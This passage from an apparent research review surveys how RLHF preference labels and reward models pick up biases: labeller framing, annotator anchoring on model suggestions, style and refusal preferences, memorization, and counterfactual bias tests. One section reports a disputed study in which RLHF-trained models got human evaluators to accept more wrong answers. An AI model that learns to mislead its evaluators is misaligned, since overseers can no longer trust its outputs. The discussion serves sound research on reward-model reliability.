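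All the participants learned the game's scoring rules, so the researchers could vary the presentation without changing what counted as success. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen displayed either the points or the regret for each clip, with no instruction to use the figure. People's choices moved towards whichever figure they saw. Teaching people to calculate one of the figures also moved their choices. When participants switched to a new game, training on points still influenced their choices, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

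Changing only the question had smaller effects. Participants who read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" judged more by points than those who read "Which path do you prefer?". Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to draw attention to expected outcomes, but it significantly moved people towards judging by regret instead. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the last result suggests that a reworded question may not measure what researchers want it to.

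Unlike most studies of labellers, this experiment also trained reward functions on the labels. In most conditions the interventions led to near-optimal play more often. In one clear exception, people who had learned to compare points gave labels that fitted the points formula better, but the resulting reward functions did worse. Labels can closely match a method's assumptions and still contain too little information to identify the goal.

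Labellers' beliefs about the purpose of the task can also affect the labels they give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own view to teach the system a norm.

### Suggestions from a language model

Some labelling tools display a language model's suggestion for a person to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. They chose from 20 themes, and a theme counted for an excerpt if at least three of the five selected it.

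The annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when they couldn't see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the display, when they could. Unanimous agreement with a suggestion rose from 8% to 38% when the tool highlighted the suggested themes in advance. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from four excerpts to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text, so an analyst could have reached a quite different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

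Some of these changes may have been improvements, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they missed. The failure rate on simple comprehension questions did not change significantly. But the suggestions raised GPT-4's score against the annotators' labels from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even though GPT-4's own labels did not change.

A manager would have had little reason to notice the effect of the suggestions, because the annotators reported more confidence with them and worked no faster, so they didn't appear to be rushing. Majority voting offers limited protection because it works best when people make independent mistakes, and all five annotators had seen the same suggestion.

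The task was to identify themes, so the figures may not apply to labelling preference pairs. If labellers followed the verdict a model showed them to a similar extent, a reward model trained on their labels would learn the assisting model's preferences, and the dataset would record them as human preferences.

### Short deadlines and single replies

A labeller with little time may accept an answer because it looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The answers and programs came from small language models before and after RLHF. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted. For questions about the passages, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%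 with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The increases are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a forum post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say their own evidence is not comprehensive. They do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

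The figures from before RLHF depend less on the disputed training. The questions had two possible answers, so someone guessing would accept half of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did only slightly better, accepting 41.0% and 46.7%, although groups of readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. Three minutes was probably too short for many of the passages, but the main experiments had no untimed group to confirm this. The time limit applied to the final evaluation, not to the labels used for training. One of the reward models was trained on labels from evaluators who had no time limit, so the study can't show that time pressure taught the models to mislead.

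Labellers with plenty of time can still see too little of a conversation. Suppose a user asks about tax rules in Georgia, and 60% of people who ask this mean the US state. One reply explains the state's rules, and another asks whether the user means the state or the country. If a correct explanation earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and each extra message subtracts 1 point, guessing earns 6 points on average and asking earns 9. But a labeller who judges only the next reply compares an explanation with a question that contains no tax rules. If such labellers usually choose the explanation, the reward model learns to score clarifying questions lower.

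Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most RLHF for language models treats each reply as a single step, and that training pipelines have not yet widely adopted feedback on longer interactions. A clarifying question resembles a move in their driving game that earns no points but brings the car closer to the goal. People who judge by immediate outcomes would undervalue both. Their experiments did not involve chatbots, so they don't show how often labellers reject a useful question or whether different wording would help.

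### The case of "delve"

Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" unusually often. One explanation is that labellers liked these words and training amplified that preference. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested this with 201 participants from India, since companies disclose little about who their labellers are. The participants compared scientific abstracts that contained overused words with versions without them. In half of the 30 main items, "delve" appeared in the first sentence. For the other half, the researchers chose the pairs whose two versions were closest in length.

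The results did not clearly support the explanation, because participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. One weakness of the comparison was that the researchers produced the plain versions by telling a language model to avoid 42 words, which may have changed the style in other ways.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) returned to the question with Meta's Llama model. Juzek and Ward developed a way to identify words that preference training may have made more common, then imitated the labelling process with human participants. The participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. This makes labellers' taste a plausible cause of the overuse, but it doesn't show that the people who labelled Llama's training data had the same taste.

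Even if they did, "artifact" may be the wrong word. Juzek and Ward point out that labellers and users may have different expectations about vocabulary. If a labeller sincerely likes "intricate", better screening or clearer instructions would not remove that preference. Developers would have to recruit people whose tastes were closer to users' tastes.

### When a constructed preference still carries signal

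Someone could accept most of these findings and still defend using the labels, because a preference that changes with the context can contain information about what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a labeller who chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for such preferences by turning a 75% chance of winning into a score gap of about 1.1.

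Two conditions have to hold. The changes must reflect considerations that ought to count, as with the noncommittal answer about Kanye West, which really is both balanced and evasive. The labelling must also cover a suitable range of contexts. Suppose people choose a short answer 90% of the time when the instructions emphasise speed and 60% of the time when they emphasise care. If half the labels come from each set of instructions, the short answer wins 75% of the time. If all the labels come from the instructions about speed, it wins 90% of the time and the score gap doubles to 2.2. Collecting more labels with the same instructions would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

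Repeating items is a cheap way to find labellers whose answers are close to random. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations requires 500 extra judgements, which add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repetition alone cannot reveal a bias that the instructions produce every time, so the researchers also recommend rewording some items.

Non-attitudes do limited damage if people without a view choose at random. If these people supply half the labels for a pair and everyone else prefers A 75% of the time, A still wins 62.5% of the comparisons, though the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 1.1 to about 0.5. If they tend to click on the left-hand answer, developers can randomise the positions and turn the habit into noise. But if they pick the longer answer because it looks like more work went into it, randomising the positions doesn't help, and the reward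 model learns to favour length.

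## What preference datasets record about how they were collected

A preference dataset contains prompts, answers and labels, but rarely the reasons for the labels. Researchers have to infer the reasons from how winning answers differ from losing ones, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, and nobody would guess that the student wanted a university earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry fit doesn't rule out the alphabet, because it treats every difference the model can represent as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

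### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to list the differences between paired answers without deciding in advance what to look for. It calls a preference measurable if it concerns a feature that varies between the answers in a pair, so that labels could reveal whether people like it, and expressed if it concerns a feature that predicts which answer people chose.

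The preferences a dataset can measure depend on the answers participants choose from. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel. A developer could therefore learn a lot about how people react to refusals from PRISM, but very little from Community Alignment.

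The method starts from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues subtract one embedding from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. This one has 32 features but uses only about four for any one pair, which pushes each feature towards a contrast that recurs across many pairs. A language model then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values.

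Up to this point the method makes no use of the labels, so developers could run it before paying anyone to label the pairs. To find the expressed preferences, the researchers fit a separate equation for each feature:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Including ℓ keeps the effect of length from being attributed to features that tend to come with longer answers. The researchers report each effect as an answer's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its predicted win rate when it has less. If the two rates are symmetrical around 50%, an effect of −31 points would mean that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%.

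Community Alignment includes some written explanations from the labellers, which the method never uses. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. On average, the features recover 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. That share ranges from 30% to 93% across datasets, so in some datasets the features leave out most of what a reward model can learn.

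### What labellers rewarded in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. The table shows the largest positive and negative effects, in percentage points, for each dataset.

| Dataset | Largest positive effect | Largest negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
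| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity; no harmful advice (+14 each) | Uncertainty or deflection; engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14 each) |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Only the word "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
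| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal answer (−34) |

LMArena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its voters disliked refusals more than any other feature, and also marked down cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) and answers that avoided sexual descriptions (−14). The setting probably contributes, because people vote on requests they wrote themselves, and someone who asks for an erotic story has little reason to vote for a chatbot that declines to write one.

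A feature that makes an answer more likely to be preferred in one dataset can make it less likely in another. The researchers had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Developers often mix such datasets, and the standard method then fits a single score to labels that contradict each other.

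The clearest artifact comes from Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did much worse than their rivals (−34). The request for diverse values had probably produced answers that brought up sustainability where it didn't belong, and labellers sensibly rejected them. When one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. Another person wanted to build a website and was told to consider its environmental impact. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn from these labels that sustainability itself is bad, and then mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to cut their emissions.

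An average preference can hide disagreement among labellers. In the Community Alignment dataset, labellers chose lists far more often than prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose. Preferences varied more from person to person on formatting than on any other feature Movva and colleagues tested. A single reward model trained on all the labels would favour lists even for the people who prefer prose.

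### Relabelling and removing pairs

Once researchers know which pairs carry an unwanted preference, they can change the labels and measure the effect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. It got 8.9% right, while guessing would get 25%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% right, and results on the rest of the test did not change significantly.

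This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed only the labels in the training. It shows that a small set of votes had a large influence on the reward model, but the voters weren't necessarily mistaken. One of the refused requests was for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers, and a voter could reasonably prefer the chatbot that wrote it. Swapping the labels replaced what these users wanted with what a developer might want, and the safety test then gave the model a higher score for agreeing with the developer.

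Deleting explicit refusals may leave a related preference in the data. When the researchers removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, which was 8.8% of the data, and estimated the effects again, answers that avoided sexual descriptions were still at the same disadvantage.

The votes also feed a public ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 swapped labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an Elo system, a lead of 112 points corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons, so choosing which votes to trust can change a rating as much as a real difference in quality would.

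### What a correlation can establish

A regression on preference labels can identify features that a model could learn from them. Movva and colleagues note that they can't tell whether their features caused anyone's choice, but that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause any.

It is harder to tell why people chose the answers they did. Suppose that answers with headings win 80 of 100 comparisons, and that in 90 of the 100 the answer with headings also came from the stronger model. Only the other ten pairs can help separate a preference for headings from a preference for better answers. If the two features coincide in all 100, no analysis of the labels can separate them, even with a million more pairs of the same kind. Controlling for length corrects for length but not for other features, such as headings.

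The feature descriptions are another source of uncertainty. On Reddit, "concise, direct advice" and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" both have large positive effects, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has a negative one. These features must differ in some way that the short descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading the underlying pairs. A later team that rebuilt the method with a different embedding model struggled to reproduce the published features and got many near-duplicates.

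Asking people for their reasons can supply some of the missing information. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into 10 or 15 dimensions. Participants saw what the model would infer from each choice and could correct it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, restricting the preference model to these dimensions improved its predictions, and the corrections could improve them further. But the dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains they examined. Most differences between chatbot answers fall outside any short list of sensible reasons, so a reward model has many other features to use.

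### What reward models memorize

Whether a reward model does use such features is a question about the trained model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, and looked for pairs that a model ranks correctly only if it has seen them in training. Their measure is called counterfactual memorization:

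memorization = P(correct ranking when the pair was in the training data) − P(correct ranking when it was left out)

To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 subsets and left out of the other five. Each person's pairs were kept together, so a model trained without one of them could not learn that person's tastes from their other labels.

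Suppose the models that saw a certain pair rank it correctly with an average probability of 0.95, and the models that didn't see it do so with a probability of only 0.40, a difference of 0.55. The general rules that the models learned from other data slightly favour the wrong answer, and training on the pair overrides them. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 has a difference of only 0.02, because the models already learned how to rank it from the rest of the data. A pair with 0.30 and 0.28 has the same difference even though the models fail on it either way, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

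They then described each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added what the datasets record about the models and the people. A small neural network used this information to predict the results for each pair. For PRISM, it explained 56% of the variance in the probability for seen pairs, 52% for unseen pairs and 39% of the variance in memorization. For Community Alignment, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%. Much of the unexplained variance may be noise, since each pair was left out of the training data for only five models.

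#### Which model wrote the answer

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote each answer had the largest average influence on all three predictions. The reward models' inputs did not include the names of the 21 models, so the reward models must have learned to recognise habits of style. On unseen pairs, they tended to score answers higher when they came from models whose answers usually won. When an answer from an unpopular model won, they often ranked the pair wrongly unless they had trained on it. This shortcut, found in real data, resembles that of the imagined reward model that learned to score a strong model's "Certainly".

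The shortcut has some basis. People's average scores put the 21 models in nearly the same order as the reward models did, and within PRISM a model's style is a fair guide to the quality of its answers. Style becomes a poor guide when a new model writes good answers in an unfamiliar style, or when a policy learns to copy a popular style without the substance. The ranking of influences also depends on how they are measured. Used alone, model identity explained only 2% of the variance in memorization, while the gap between the user's two scores explained 21%. Which model wrote the answers seems to matter mostly in combination with other features.

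#### Who was recruited, and when

One model wrote everything in Community Alignment, so authorship does not vary. In this dataset, the labellers' characteristics mattered more than anything except the margin of preference. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to reach people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models were memorizing an artifact of recruitment.

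That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely. People with less schooling may simply want different answers, and Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists over prose varied with education in this same dataset. But Prolific, a company that collects people's judgements of chatbots, reports in *The State of HUMAINE* that demographics explain only about 1% of those judgements. Separating the two explanations would require recruiting people with the same education in both waves.

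#### Easy pairs and exceptions

Verhoeven and colleagues found that models memorized the clear cases, although one might expect them to learn general rules for these and memorize the difficult ones. When a person had scored one answer far above the other, training on the pair greatly improved the models' ranking of it, but a similarly large gap hardly helped them rank unseen pairs.

The Bradley-Terry loss is a likely reason for this pattern, because it keeps falling as the score gap grows, even after the model ranks the pair correctly. Widening a correct gap from 1 to 4 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.02, so training can lower the loss by exaggerating gaps the model already gets right. For PRISM, the researchers had also built the user's margin into the loss, which may have strengthened the pattern. They found it in Community Alignment too, where they had to estimate the margin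 from prompts that several people saw. "Easy" here means easy for the person who gave the scores, and PRISM participants' scores are not always consistent.

The models favoured longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked, and they applied these general rules to unseen pairs. They had to memorize the exceptions, such as pairs in which a one-word reply or a refusal won. A policy in training constantly produces answers that its reward model has never seen, so the general rules determine its reward far more often than the memorized exceptions do.

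These results come from small models. Verhoeven and colleagues used a Llama model with one billion parameters and trained low-rank adapters with about 2% as many. This method takes less compute than full training and tends to cause less memorization. They also trained for three passes through the data to make memorization easier to study, although accuracy was best after one. A reduced check on PRISM, using a three-billion-parameter model and ten subsets instead of 25, gave strongly correlated results. Commercial reward models can be much larger, and whether they memorize the same things is unknown.

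### Preferences that came before the labels

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. The base model may already favour some answers over others, so a quirk that seems to come from the labels may have come from the base model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with exhaustive token search. They give a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer and have it score every token in its vocabulary, meaning every word or word fragment it can process. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one. In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, the model built on Google's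 Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The new study extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

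Those ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from one dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

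The difference was already present in the base models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the same words, before any reward training, and found the same split. They also turned the comparison into a score, using the log-ratio that makes DPO possible. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, then log q − log p acts as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words distort this measure, so they weighted it by how often the models would use the word:

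score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a log-ratio with a magnitude of about 7, but the weighting reduces its score to almost zero. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a weighted score of 0.44. "Freedom" scored above "Love" by this measure in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

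Preference labels may explain why a difference persists between two reward models trained on the same labels, though they can't have caused it. If few preference pairs contrast an answer about love with one about freedom, the data barely measure that preference and provide little signal for changing the base model's initial ranking. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that more data narrowed the gap.

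Their results also matter for the memorization study, because all of its reward models started from Llama. Some of the general rules these models applied to unseen pairs could have come from Llama rather than from PRISM or Community Alignment. This problem affects the memorization figures less, because they compare models with the same base, some of which saw a pair and some of which did not.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to the questions people normally ask. Christian and colleagues reply that their earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. A developer who suspects that the labels caused a quirk can at least check whether the base model already had it, and train a second reward model from a different base model on the same labels. If both reward models show the quirk, the labels are more likely to be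 the source, though both base models could also have learned it from similar internet text.

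## Tests that alter an answer and watch the reward model's score

Patterns in a preference dataset show what a reward model could have learned from it. To find out what the model did learn, researchers change one attribute of an answer, keep the rest the same and compare the scores of the two versions. Suppose an answer about asthma inhalers scores 1.8 points, and 2.1 with "Hope this helps!" added at the end. The medical content is identical, so the closing phrase must have caused the 0.3-point increase.

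A single counterfactual pair may be unusual, so researchers average over many. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's bias towards an attribute A as

R(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ and y₀ are versions of an answer with and without the attribute, r is the score, and E is the average over prompts and pairs. By the Bradley-Terry formula, with a bonus of 0.3 points, the version with the attribute would win about 57% of comparisons against the version without it.

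Rare attributes hardly ever appear in ordinary answers, and answers with a common attribute tend to differ from those without it in other ways too. This makes it hard to isolate an attribute's effect by comparing the average scores of ordinary answers with and without it, though that would be simpler than altering answers.

A positive R(A) isn't always a fault, since adding a correct explanation should raise the score. Each study therefore needs a standard for how the score should have changed. Some researchers use edits that can't affect which answer is better, or questions with a known correct answer. Others rely on judgments from people or another language model.

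### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) builds on RewardBench, a common test that gives a reward model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and checks whether the better one scores higher. The researchers devised 28 transformations that preserve either the meaning of the text or the correct ranking. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding a space on either side of every punctuation mark, and some imitate typos or speech recognition errors. Others apply only to code, mathematics or unsafe requests. The researchers tested ten reward models from near the top of the RewardBench rankings on the transformed text.

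In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one gave it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favoured boxes could get every question right without checking any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a model from the developer Skywork fell from 95% correct to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models tested. Eight others lost between 2 and 19 points, and one gained a point.

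The format must have decided the Skywork model's ranking in at least 22 of every 100 pairs. But the model still ranked nearly three-quarters of the pairs correctly when the format favoured the wrong answer, so it was responding to the mathematics too. The experiment shows that the original test overstated most of the models' ability to judge mathematics, but not where the models learned to favour boxes, because the artifact was in the test.

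Other edits affected the same Skywork model very unevenly:

| Edit | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92% | 90% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes that have different computer codes | 90% | 59% |
| Mark every line of both programs "# bad" | 93% | 93% |
| Mark the correct program "# bad" and the faulty one "# good" | 93% | 22% |
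| Append each program to the end of the other, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

Guessing would get 50%, so a result of 22% means the model usually followed the comments instead of the code. All ten models did worse on this edit, and eight fell below 50%. The comments are a verdict written beside the answer, like the imaginary green tick that labellers came to trust. Misleading comments do make a program worse, and a human reviewer might mark it down, but that would hardly justify ranking a program that fails above one that works.

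The result for paraphrases is less certain because a language model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand, so some of the 16-point fall may come from changes in meaning. The edits also changed how the models ranked. Seven of the ten models score each answer separately, and the most accurate of these on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

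### Adding a fault and asking people

Many edits change the quality of an answer, so someone has to judge whether the edited version is better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people make that judgment. They used a language model to exaggerate one of five features in ordinary answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. In their jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

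The researchers tested each feature with 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from a public chatbot site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where an unspecific answer is plainly a flaw. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

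The study reports two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

A model can have the same skew as a group of people and still disagree with them about individual pairs. If each prefers the flattering answer in half of the pairs, for example, they could disagree about every pair. For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

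Overall, models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, including 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. The reward models' average miscalibration was 39.4%. It was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, so the reward models matched people's choices less often than random guessing would have.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary human variation. Bansal and colleagues' labellers often disagreed with the majority too, so a perfectly human-like model might score badly on this measure. Ties may also inflate the figure, because people could call a tie in four of the five tests, and the formula counts any result other than a majority for the exaggerated version as a vote against it. Neither human variation nor ties easily explain a rate above 50%.

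Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the features in 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify such small imbalances into strong preferences.

Part of that amplification could come from the way skew is calculated. A 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a reward model learned this bonus and scored pairs of answers that differed only in jargon, it would score the answer with more jargon higher every time. The model's skew would be 100%, even though it had learned the labellers' slight preference accurately. The average score difference R(A) avoids this problem because it measures the size of the bonus.

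On the exaggerated pairs, the amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Counting wins instead of points can make a weak preference look strong, but it can't reverse the preference. People may have noticed the features more easily in these pairs than in ordinary answers, where many things differ at once. The questions were all single messages in English, so the figures may not apply to longer conversations, where flattery has more time to build up.

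### Questions with a known answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mostly used correctness as their standard. They tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length and with a verbose version of the correct one. The verbose solutions averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds averaged between 170 and 185.

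| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution at normal length | Prefers the correct solution when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers. By contrast, the newer models often scored a wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare these models with versions trained on uncurated data. The rewriting instructions also asked for more explanation and context, so the models could have been reacting to poor explanations in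 the added text.

Across the varied questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, all four recent models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Taken alone, these correlations would give the wrong impression that the models reward length itself. In ordinary answers, length probably accompanies other qualities that the models reward, although the models may also treat mathematics differently from other subjects.

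To test how the models treat doubt, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They reasoned that a good reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer, because the warning makes the error less harmful. The models generally preferred the confident version. Hedging a correct answer also made them 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to rank it above a confident wrong one. On one of the four question sets, however, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time.

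To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, because there is some reason to favor the user's answer when the model can't identify the correct one. With the suggestion, the models preferred the user's wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. This test is narrower than Bharadwaj and colleagues' earlier test of flattering and agreeable wording in general, but it has a clear correct answer.

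The order of the four options listed in a prompt also affected accuracy, even though these reward models score one answer at a time rather than comparing answers side by side. In one test with the options written out in a sentence, the position of the correct option changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics by 24.3 points, but had no effect on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first.

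The last test looked for a preference for particular models' writing styles. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers calculated how probable ten language models found the text, per byte. They then compared each model with the rest:

style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other models

A high score means that the answer resembles m's own writing more than the other models' writing. Subtracting the median matters because every model assigns high probability to plain, common phrasing. The correlation between style score and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style scores of particular language models. At most, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that style accounts for about 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranked the answers.

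This is weaker evidence than the other tests, because nobody rewrote an answer in a different model's style. If one language model writes better answers, a good reward model should give higher scores to text that resembles them. The result does fit Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models learned which models usually won in PRISM.

Reward models score on different scales, so comparing point changes between them can be misleading. On RewardBench 2, better answers scored 10.7 points more than worse ones on average under Skywork-Qwen-8B, but only 2.8 points more under AllenAI-Llama-8B. A one-point bias would overturn far more rankings in the second model. Fein and colleagues mostly report how often a ranking changes, which avoids this problem.

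### Searching for biases nobody suspected

In all of these tests, someone has to suspect an attribute first. Wang and colleagues built an automated search for biases that nobody had thought of. It uses a second measure, J(A), the share of pairs in which a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, so the reward model tends to give a higher score to the version with the attribute even though the judge usually prefers the one without it.

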